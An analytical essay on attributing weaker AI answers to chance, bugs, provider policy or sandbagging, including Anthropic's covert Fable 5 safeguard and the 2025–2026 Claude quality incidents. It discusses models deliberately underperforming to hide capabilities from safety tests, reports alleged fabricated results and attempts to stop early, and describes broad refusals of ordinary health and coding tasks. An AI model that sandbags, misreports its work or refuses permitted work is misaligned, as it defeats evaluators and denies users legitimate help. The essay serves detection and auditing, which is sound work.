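# Telling deliberate withholding from ordinary error in AI models

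## Kinds of failure and the statistics for comparing them

Most people use a large language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time, over the internet. A provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google runs the model on its own servers. Customers send a prompt to an endpoint, the address where the provider serves the model, and get text back. They can't see the model or the software around it, so when an answer is wrong or unusually lacking in detail, they have little evidence of the cause. The cause may be chance, a task beyond the model's ability, or a faulty server. The system may also have been able to give a better answer but didn't, because the provider set it up that way or because the model underperformed on purpose.

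Choosing between these explanations is the problem of attribution. It matters to anyone who pays for a particular model, and it also matters for safety, because developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that hides its abilities in such a test could reach the public with fewer safeguards than it should have. Attribution is hard partly because language models' answers vary randomly, so a model can answer the same question well one time and badly another without anyone intending it.

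### Why the same prompt can succeed and then fail

At each step a model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The server draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If a model halfway through a calculation gives the right digit a 95% probability and a wrong one 5%, the wrong digit will enter the text one time in twenty, and the model will build the rest of the calculation on it. Long answers contain many such points. If a task has 20 steps that each go right 99% of the time, and the model never recovers from a slip, it will complete about 82% of attempts. The other 18% are stochastic failures, produced by the same model that succeeded on the rest.

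Many services offer a setting, the temperature, that controls how random the draw is. Answers vary in practice even at temperature zero, where the server always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which depends on what other customers are sending. A tiny numerical difference is enough to reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens, after which the two answers diverge. Some users also can't lower the temperature. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error when a request sets any temperature but the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to many providers' models.

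The resulting variation is large enough to mislead. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI agents that build web software, includes two runs of the same coding model on the same 980 tasks at temperature zero, and 113 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail. On one project the pass rate fell from 30% to zero, and a developer who worked only on that project might well have concluded that the provider had weakened the model. A small change in the total can also hide larger changes in which tasks pass. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), a baseline agent passed 88 of 100 tasks on one run and 91 on another, but it failed six tasks it had passed the first time and passed nine it had failed. Runs also disagree outside coding. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents judged whether samples of financial data showed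 predictable returns, and for three of the models, two runs on identical data disagreed 12%, 15% and 20% of the time.

### Four causes of a bad answer

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) writes the score on a question as s = x + ε, where x is the average score the model would get if it answered that question many times, and ε is how far a single attempt differs from that average by chance. This notation helps separate failures due to chance, which come from ε, from failures with other causes. A model with x = 0.8 on some task will fail it one time in five, and asking again will usually bring a correct answer.

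The remaining three causes lower x. The first is inability, where the model cannot do the task no matter how someone asks. The second is a systematic fault, an unintended defect that lowers quality in a repeatable way, such as a server bug that cuts off the end of long prompts. The third is withholding, where the system gives a worse answer than it could because a provider's policy or the model's own strategy calls for it. Asking the same question many times averages out ε and gives a good estimate of x. Repetition can therefore separate chance from these three causes, but it cannot separate the three from one another, which is most of the difficulty in attributing a failure.

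*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary problems that most people can solve. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of each problem, their average fell to 85.8%. These models could solve nearly all of the problems but did not always do so, so one failure on a simple question is poor evidence of either inability or holding back.

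Systematic errors are easy to mistake for deliberate ones. The models in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had to follow paths through images and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the identical wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. With so many possible sequences, independent random errors would rarely match that often, so the errors were systematic. But the study treats them as a weakness in visual tracking, and nothing in it suggests that anyone arranged them.

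A single success proves that a model has an ability, but repeated failure, however often it happens, doesn't prove that the ability is missing. Researchers therefore use elicitation, meaning any attempt to bring out a model's best performance, from better prompts to further training. If the score jumps, the model probably had the ability already, but if it stays low, the elicitation may have been too weak. Taylor and colleagues faced this problem when they wrote the rules for an exercise in which one team had to spot underperforming models that another team had built. They barred the honest models from scoring more than five points below the originals, because they knew of no reliable way to verify that a model had lost a capability.

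### Withholding, refusal and fallback

Withholding takes two forms. In policy-driven degradation, the provider designs the service to give worse answers, for instance by sending some requests to a cheaper model. In sandbagging, the model itself deliberately underperforms because of its training, instructions in a prompt, or its own reasoning about what a high score would lead to. The two can coincide, as when a provider has a policy of training its model to sandbag on chemistry questions.

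Researchers define sandbagging differently. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, count any underperformance during an evaluation as sandbagging if it was "not accidental", whether the developer or the AI system initiated it. This broad definition works for evaluators who only want to know whether a score is too low. It is less useful for working out who or what caused the low score, because the remedy depends on whether the developer or the model initiated the underperformance.

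Open refusals and visible fallbacks differ from covert withholding because the user is told about them. In an open refusal, the system declines to answer. In a visible fallback, it passes a flagged request to a weaker model and tells the user so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes both. When a classifier (a program that screens requests) detects a restricted topic such as cybersecurity, Anthropic's apps hand the request to an older Opus model and notify the user. Developers using the model's programming interface get a block with a stated reason unless they opt in to a fallback. A visible fallback is a form of policy-driven degradation, but the notice identifies policy as the cause of the lower quality. Attribution is harder with safeguards like the one Fable 5 had at launch, which, Fortune (2026) reported, weakened answers about advanced AI development without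 telling the user.

Visibility is also a matter of degree. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch to the older model in a separate log event, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task. The provider had disclosed the fallback, but someone reading only the answers could have mistaken the older model's work for Fable's.

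### Whether a drop is more than chance

Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 tasks one week and 74 of 100 the next. Has the service got worse?

The usual procedure starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption under test, which in this case is that nothing has changed. The tester then works out how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as big as the one observed. The measure of chance variation is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured result and the true value. For pass-or-fail tasks the squared standard error of a pass rate p is p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of tasks, and for two independent sets of tasks the squares add:

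√(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.74 × 0.26/100) ≈ 0.059

That is 5.9 percentage points, so the 6-point drop is about one standard error. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would turn up in about 31% of such comparisons.

Testers commonly raise an alarm only when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here means a change of nearly 12 points. An unchanged model will exceed that threshold in 5% of comparisons, which is the test's false-alarm rate. A customer who ran a fresh comparison every week for a year should therefore expect two or three false alarms even if the model never changed.

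The other kind of mistake is to miss a real decline. Power is how often a test flags degradation of a given size when it is present. If the true pass rate really has fallen from 80% to 74%, a comparison with 100 tasks in each week will flag it only about 17% of the time. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks needed. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 80% power and separate tasks in each period, it comes to

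n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.74 × 0.26) / 0.06² ≈ 768

or roughly 770 tasks in each period. Few customers run anything like that many. The customer who tests 100 tasks and finds no significant change has learned very little, because the test would have missed a genuine 6-point drop about five times out of six. Larger benchmarks help less than one might hope: *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing model scores, warns that on a few thousand items a 2-point gap between two models is frequently within the noise.

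The best way to get the same power with fewer tasks is to run identical tasks in both periods and compare them one by one, which removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others. If 12 of the 100 tasks went from pass to fail and 6 went from fail to pass, the drop is still 6 points, but the standard error shrinks to 4.2 and the number of tasks needed falls to about 385. Asking each question several times also helps. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the average over questions noisier.

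A hundred coding tasks from five projects carry less information than a hundred unrelated ones, because whatever goes wrong in one task is likely to go wrong in others from the same project. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large once the calculation allowed for the grouping. A tester who ignores the grouping and tests at the 5% significance level will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time.

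### Why significance does not settle intent

If the tester now runs 5,000 tasks in each period and finds a fall from 80% to 70%, chance is no longer a serious explanation. The fall could still come from a server bug, a decision to save money or a model that has begun to sandbag. Another 5,000 tasks would measure the drop more precisely but wouldn't help distinguish these causes, since each lowers x in the same way. A p-value of 0.001 means that an unchanged system would produce a gap at least this large once in a thousand comparisons, not that there is a 99.9% probability that somebody held something back.

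A measured difference cannot by itself show whether a systematic drop was intended. That takes evidence of who made a choice, what they knew and what they expected to follow. A large drop is not the most suspicious kind, because an accidental fault that hits every request is far easier to see than a deliberate policy with a narrow trigger, the topic, word or user trait that switches the degradation on. For example, a policy that ruined every answer on a topic making up 1% of requests would lower an 80% pass rate to 79.2%. A tester would need about 40,000 tasks in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop in the overall score.

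### What each investigator can see

An ordinary user sees text, response times and any notices the provider chooses to show. Users can repeat prompts, vary them and keep records, which is enough to establish that quality differs between two dates or two topics. A minority can also see token probabilities, which the server uses to draw each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a survey of OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many models, in which 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) supplied them. These probabilities remove much of the luck of sampling. If a multiple-choice answer is a single token, the probability on the correct token gives x directly, without asking the question fifty times.

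Auditors may get more access if the provider agrees. An auditor who has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, can run the model on separate hardware, inspect its internal activity or train it further to see whether hidden ability emerges. Tice and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement, grey-box access, in which the tester may alter the weights without seeing their values. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and could read its full written reasoning. Such an arrangement can reveal a good deal about sandbagging, but because it gives access to the model rather than to the service that customers use, it would not reveal a routing rule that the provider later added to the public endpoint.

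A regulator with the legal power to demand documents can obtain the configuration files, change logs and internal messages that contain evidence of routing rules. These can show that an engineer switched a filter on and what the company expected it to do, which no amount of sampled text can show. Documents are weaker evidence about sandbagging that nobody ordered. If a model learned to sandbag in training without its developer's knowledge, there may be no document recording this, and the regulator will need an auditor with access to the weights.

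## How a provider can weaken answers without saying so

The clearest case of covert degradation in a commercial AI model became public because the provider documented it. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports a new model's test results and safeguards. Anthropic wrote on page 13 that the service would degrade its answers to some requests about building advanced AI models, and that users would not see this happen. This statement set off an outcry, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

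### The Fable 5 safeguard

In its launch post, Anthropic listed the areas in which classifiers would intercept requests: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Each had a visible fallback to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic left a fourth area, "frontier LLM development", out of that list and described it in the system card.

Willison (2026), a programmer, copied the original passage onto his blog. Its examples of frontier development were building pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and longest stage of a model's training), building systems that spread training over many machines, and designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but the service would limit the model's effectiveness through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning".

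Anthropic explained in the same part of the card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. It was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical restriction would also stop people willing to break the terms. After the launch, a spokesperson added a national-security argument, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the safeguards keep adversaries of the United States from using Claude to optimise their own AI chips.

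These reasons for restricting the model don't explain why Anthropic hid the restriction. Anthropic explained that only when it reversed the policy, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so the developer needs time to make it robust. An invisible safeguard doesn't give users this feedback, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly, with few false positives, and release the model sooner. The argument makes sense as engineering, but without that feedback an honest customer also can't find out that the safeguard has caught their work by mistake.

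Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These figures imply a heavy effect on a few customers. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected roughly 30% or more of their requests. They may well have been heavier users than most, which would lower the share. At ten times the average traffic, it would be about 3%.

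Within days, Anthropic stopped hiding the policy's effect on answers but kept the restriction on frontier development. On June 10, after researchers had objected to the secrecy, it apologised and announced that from that week flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests about cybersecurity and biology already did. On June 11 it replaced the passage in the system card and noted the change in a changelog.

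### How the service can change an answer

Anthropic named its methods but didn't explain which it applied to which requests. How such methods work in general is well understood, though, and they all need a way to identify which requests to degrade.

Anthropic uses classifiers for this. A classifier typically takes in the user's message, often with the earlier conversation, and computes a score for how likely the text is to belong to a restricted topic. If the score passes the provider's threshold, the service applies the intervention. Because the classifier uses only text, a student's exercise on distributed training may score as high as a competitor's real project. Lowering the threshold catches more of the intended targets but also more users who aren't targets. Screening adds a little delay, but if the service screens every request, the delay won't show which ones it flagged. An abrupt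 change in answer quality between two requests that differ only slightly is a more useful clue, because one may fall just above the threshold and the other just below it.

**Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives. The provider's software might add an instruction to keep the answer general and leave out implementation details, or it might remove some of the material the user supplied. The model then answers the altered request well, so the answer may be fluent and correct but oddly vague for a specific question. Sometimes the model's output also refers to an instruction the user never gave, particularly in its written reasoning, if the user can see that. Added text could also raise the input token count on the customer's bill, unless the provider subtracts it.

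**Steering vectors** leave the prompt alone and act on the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, h. To find a steering vector, engineers can run the model on two contrasting sets of examples, such as careful and careless solutions, average the lists for each set and subtract one average from the other. The result, v, is a direction that roughly corresponds to the contrast. When the classifier flags a request, the server adds some of v at one or more layers while the model writes:

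h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. A small value might make the model a little less thorough, while a large one pushes the internal activity far from anything that occurred in training and tends to make the text repetitive or incoherent. Steering adds no words to the prompt and hardly changes the response time, but it shifts token probabilities throughout the answer, which a tester could measure on an endpoint that reveals them.

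**Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** (PEFT) is a cheap form of further training. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights and produces a second full-sized model, whereas PEFT freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. In the most common version, low-rank adaptation, the add-on to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If the weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, the add-on's two matrices, B and A, together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A server can keep this add-on in memory and apply it only to flagged requests. Engineers could train it on mediocre answers about the restricted topic, so that the model writes mediocre answers in its usual style. Because the training favours plausible text, a reader is unlikely to recognise the weakening from a single answer. The evidence would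 be statistical, either in token probabilities or in a pattern of failures confined to one subject.

Attempts to make a model's answers less useful can also visibly disrupt its reasoning. In section 7.6 of the system card, Anthropic reported that early prototypes of its safeguard had caused "repeated reasoning failures" in the model. It found these failures while looking for signs of distress in a welfare assessment, and they resembled a problem it had already documented in an earlier model. The card describes the safeguard only as a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and doesn't identify the technique used in the prototypes.

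Anthropic found that the model showed no more apparent distress with the launched version of the safeguard than without it. The finding covers only distress, so the reasoning failures may have continued. It does suggest that a developer can find and remove the signs of a crude prototype before release. Anthropic could compare the same model with the safeguard on and off, which no customer could do.

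### Routing and reasoning effort

A provider can also weaken answers by silently passing requests to a smaller model, leaving the main model unchanged. Some press reports described the Fable 5 safeguard this way. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the program would default to a less capable model, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that it would "quietly reroute requests". But Anthropic had ruled this out for frontier development in the original system card: "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." The policy that later replaced the safeguard did switch requests to Opus 4.8, but with a notice.

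The difference matters to a tester because hidden routing should leave a more consistent trace. A smaller model has its own speed, style, knowledge gaps and token probabilities, which recur in every answer it writes. The model name attached to a response doesn't help, because the provider's software supplies it. A drop in quality may not be obvious either. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks in a command-line environment, Anthropic measured 82.7% for Opus 4.8 and 88.0% for Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5. If a provider secretly sent all of a customer's requests to the weaker model, the success rate on similar tasks would fall by about five percentage points, which is hard to tell from chance without hundreds of tasks.

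Reduced reasoning effort is harder still to identify. Current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a provider can allow more or less of it. Less reasoning saves the provider money and generally lowers accuracy on difficult problems. It also tends to produce quicker responses and fewer output tokens, both of which a customer can record. But the amount of reasoning also varies by chance and with task difficulty, and more isn't always better. On Vending-Bench, a simulation in which the model runs a small business, Fable 5 did best at "high" effort rather than at the higher "max" setting. A customer who sees token counts fall therefore has reason to test quality, but can't conclude from the counts alone that it has dropped.

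Providers can apply all these methods at inference, when the server produces an answer, without changing the trained model. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that this makes them much easier to hide than a change in what a company trains its model to do. A provider can switch an intervention on for a small group and off again within hours. Forethought thinks the Fable 5 safeguard plausibly conflicted with the published constitution that Anthropic trains Claude to follow, even though the constitution had not changed.

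### How the policy became known

People learned about the safeguard by reading the system card. Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, also traces the backlash to that paragraph and says criticism built within hours of the release. Engadget instead reports that researchers noticed the model handling their requests oddly. This account is less convincing, partly because it describes quiet rerouting, which the safeguard did not do.

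No outside group appears to have published a measurement that detected the safeguard while it was active, though there were complaints. AINews (2026), a daily digest of online discussion about AI, summarises a Reddit thread in which one user described repeated trouble when using Fable 5 to manage language models on a local computer. Fable 5 allegedly cut the amount of text a local model could handle to 256 tokens and switched off that model's reasoning mode. Another complaint was that Fable 5 had fabricated results when asked to analyse a model's internal activity.

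A user might see such behaviour from a deliberately weakened assistant or from one making an ordinary mistake. The thread was about the passage in the system card, so the people posting in it already suspected sabotage and had a reason to blame it for their failures. AINews describes no controlled comparison, such as the same tasks on another subject or on a model without the safeguard. Running a small model at home is also somewhat different from the frontier development that Anthropic meant to target, although a classifier can flag it by mistake.

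However, the next day's AINews digest (2026) mentions testers who found Fable 5 unusually strong at post-training, the later stage of building a model, in which developers refine its behaviour. Perhaps the classifier didn't cover that kind of work or missed the requests. Neither set of anecdotes can show how often the safeguard triggered or how much it weakened an answer when it did.

The policy's narrow trigger also made it harder to detect, since at 0.03% of traffic it would barely have changed the service's average quality. A tester who already knew the topic could have focused on it, but in this case Anthropic supplied that knowledge. Without page 13, the affected customers would have seen a model that was excellent at most things and disappointing in their own specialty, as they would with a model that had a real gap in its abilities.

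### What visible fallback lets outsiders count

Anthropic's visible safeguards affected many more requests, and several groups measured them within weeks. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, 3.7 points below Mythos 5. With 445 trials for each model, that gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, even if every trial is treated as independent, so the scores alone would not have met the usual threshold for statistical significance. But Anthropic also reported that in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard triggered and Opus 4.8 finished the task. That simple count gives a specific explanation for a gap that might otherwise have been dismissed as noise.

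It also allows a rough estimate of how much each fallback lowered the score. If Fable 5 did as well as Mythos 5 on the trials it completed alone, the entire gap between them came from the remaining fifth, where Fable 5's score must have been about 18 points lower. That is much more than the 5.3 points separating Mythos 5 from Opus 4.8 over the whole benchmark. Opus may be particularly weak at the flagged tasks, or it may have done worse because it was taking over work that another model had begun. Chance could also account for part of the difference.

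Outsiders could do this counting without Anthropic's help. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 questions from a collection of common health searches into Fable 5 between June 9 and 12. The service passed 243 of them (48.6%) to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so the rate on an everyday subject could be near one half even when the rate across the whole service was low.

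A notice on the screen let the six researchers map part of a commercial safety filter in four days. Fable 5 fell back on 88.9% of questions about cancer, 79.3% of those about reproductive health and 63.1% of those about how an illness was likely to turn out, but on none about treatment. It also fell back on 95% of prompts containing the word "survive". Adiniaev and colleagues concluded that the classifier was responding to the names of diseases and the framing of questions, not to any sign of harmful intent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, used for comparison, answered 218 of the 243 questions that Fable 5 had passed on. The researchers asked each question only once and took the first 500 in alphabetical order, which groups questions that open with the same word, so the exact rates may not hold for health questions in general.

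When Fable 5 refused a question and Opus 4.8 answered it instead, benchmark organisations had to decide whose ability they were measuring. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The first figure is closer to what a customer with fallback switched on would receive. The second would put Fable 5 in 94th place, and someone who saw only that number might conclude that the model was bad at science.

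On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, the evaluators reported a pass rate of 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for tasks where the safeguards had brought in Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis, another testing firm, instead published a single combined score for its index of ten tests and reported that about 8% of the tasks had fallen back to another model.

The most extreme result came from ProgramBench, a programming benchmark on which Fable 5 refused all 200 tasks, according to the second AINews digest. Refusals are easy to tell apart from failed attempts, but if the service had instead returned deliberately poor programs, the model would have appeared unable to program.

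Counting refusals separately can reverse a conclusion about whether a model has got worse. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 looked weaker than earlier Claude models on the raw scores for two medical question sets, MedQA and PubMedQA. On the questions it answered, it matched or beat every other model in the comparison. Its refusal rate ranged from 8.0% to 99.4% depending on the benchmark, while the two earlier Claude models in the study showed no such refusals. The paper attributes the shortfall to refusal rather than lack of competence. That is probably right where refusals were few, but the answered questions are not a random sample. If the filter tended to remove harder questions, the remaining score would overstate the model's ability, and at a refusal rate of 99.4% there are almost no answers to score.

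All these figures describe the filters as Anthropic had set them at the time. Anthropic can retune a classifier without changing the model's weights, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that it adjusted its safety interventions again when it released Fable 5.1 on September 1. If the fallback is visible, a tester can repeat the count after each change and see whether the rate has moved.

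## How noise, bugs and product changes produce the same symptoms

Users who suspect a provider has weakened a model seldom have a document like the Fable 5 system card to check. Answers can get worse, or seem to, even when the provider is trying to keep quality constant.

### Variation that nobody chose

The rounding differences that make answers vary at temperature zero are easy to measure on a model whose weights are public. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model a thousand times and got 80 different answers. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and later splits produced the rest. Thinking Machines then rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests in a batch no longer affected the order of the additions, and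 all thousand answers were identical. The fix slows the server down, so a commercial provider has a reason to accept the variation. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of the fix took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so load changed which answer a user got in the Thinking Machines experiment, but the answers didn't get worse. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. For load to lower average quality in this way, the rounding would have to favour wrong tokens over right ones. Some users still infer that busy servers give worse answers, and one commenter cited the experiment for this claim in a discussion copied by frontpage, a mirror of the forum Hacker News.

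The tester's equipment can also change a score. In many coding tests, the model writes and runs programs inside a container, a walled-off part of a computer with its own limits on memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six sets of limits, from strict to none. The pass rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones. The gap between the top models on a leaderboard is often smaller than that.

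Crashes explain only part of this gap. Under strict limits, infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts, often because a brief spike in memory use shut the container down. Tripling the limits cut these errors to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Raising the limits further added almost 4 points to the score but cut errors by only 1.6 points, since the model could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages. This works with generous limits, but under tight ones the container runs out of memory before the model writes any code. A tester who moves to a smaller machine between two runs could record a lower score for a model that hasn't changed.

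The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of bug-fixing tasks, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends treating leaderboard gaps below 3 points with scepticism unless the setups are documented and matched. Its engineers also noticed, but did not formally measure, that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the service responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. Slow responses alone can turn passes into failures on a timed test, and an outside tester could easily conclude that the provider was deliberately lowering quality at peak hours.

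### The bugs of August 2025

On August 29, 2025, Anthropic posted a status notice acknowledging that Claude Opus 4.1 had given worse answers to some requests between 17:30 UTC on August 25 and 02:00 on August 28 (IsDown, *Outage in Anthropic*, 2025). A rollout of Anthropic's inference stack, the software that runs the model, had caused the problem, and the company had since reversed it. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, called the incident notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded.

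By September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed two further problems in other models. Later that month, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the whole episode to three overlapping bugs.

The first began on August 5, when routing software started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced load between servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so one customer could have repeated problems while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

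The second bug, a misconfiguration on August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. English answers might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. It affected Sonnet 4 until September 2, and Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, which matches the 56.5-hour incident.

The third was in the step that picks the next token. To save time, the servers used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and a compiler fault sometimes made that method miss the most probable one. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other models. Whether it appeared depended on the batch size and on whether debugging tools were on, so a prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault. Anthropic removed the workaround in late August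 because its engineers believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

The third bug was a systematic fault, because it lowered the model's average score, though to a user it would have looked like bad luck. Only the second bug was easy to tell from deliberate weakening, since a provider that wanted to weaken its answers would have no reason to put Thai characters in them. An answer from the wrong server contained no such sign of a bug.

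Anthropic had difficulty finding the bugs even with full access. Complaints began in early August, but the company didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Outsiders have to rely on the company's account of the causes, but the postmortem gives dates, names the hardware and includes code that reproduces part of the fault, which makes it far easier to check than a bare denial.

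### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs the model through a harness, which is software that adds instructions, manages the conversation history and sets options such as reasoning effort. A change to the harness can therefore make the same model perform worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed weeks of complaints in spring 2026 to three such changes. None of them affected customers who called the models directly through the developer API.

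On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking sometimes made the program look frozen. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog box and users could reverse it, though most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the high default on April 7 after users complained.

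The second change, on March 26, was meant to reduce the processing needed to resume an idle session. Anthropic's servers keep recently processed text in a cache to avoid processing it again. After an hour without activity the cached text would be gone anyway, so the harness was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and use tools oddly. The deletions also kept the servers from reusing cached text, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

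On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. When complaints continued, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and they withdrew the instruction on April 20.

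Anthropic made the first and third changes deliberately, with the stated aims of shortening waits and answers. It knew that lowering the effort setting would reduce quality somewhat, which makes that change a mild and open form of policy-driven degradation. It did not expect the word limit to reduce quality, so the harm to coding was an unintended defect. The caching bug was a systematic fault. A customer could not have distinguished the three cases by their symptoms, because in each one the assistant seemed less capable than before.

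The changes also reached different users on different dates, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated internal experiments made the caching bug hard for the company's staff to reproduce. An outside benchmark would probably have missed it too, since testers rarely leave a session idle for an hour in the middle of a task. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints reflected real problems in the harness, not in the models.

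### What users' evidence could show

Before Anthropic published that explanation, users had tried to work out the cause themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reported on a widely shared GitHub post in which a senior director at the chip company AMD wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". The figures in the post also appear in benvanik's longer *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Claude wrote this analysis from one programmer's logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions between January 30 and April 1.

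Claude read 6.6 files per edit up to February 12, but only 2.0 after March 8. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the user interrupted it more than six times as often per tool call. Claude Code stopped showing the reasoning text in early March, so the analysis estimated its length from the coded signature that each block of reasoning still carried. Where both were visible, the lengths of the signature and the reasoning had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, median reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters to 720 in late February and 600 in March.

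This analysis is much better evidence than a general impression because it records what the tool did, and the shifts are too large to be sampling noise. It makes a good case that Claude Code was behaving differently in this programmer's work, but it is much weaker evidence of why, because the work had changed too. In February the programmer ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project, and in early March five to ten or more across ten projects. The number of files read per edit also depends heavily on the task. It fell from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 the following week. That drop was steeper than the later one, and it happened within the period that the analysis treats as good.

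Some of the other figures are unreliable. A script that caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the programmer had written the script in response to this behaviour and, according to the analysis, had not needed it earlier. If the script wasn't running in February, its zero count for that month doesn't show that the behaviour was absent.

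The analysis also argues that Anthropic had begun rationing reasoning according to server load, because the gap between the longest and shortest hourly median signatures grew from 2.6-fold to 8.8-fold. The longest median came from 1 a.m., an hour with only 13 blocks of reasoning. Without that hour and another with 50 blocks, the gap is 2.6-fold again.

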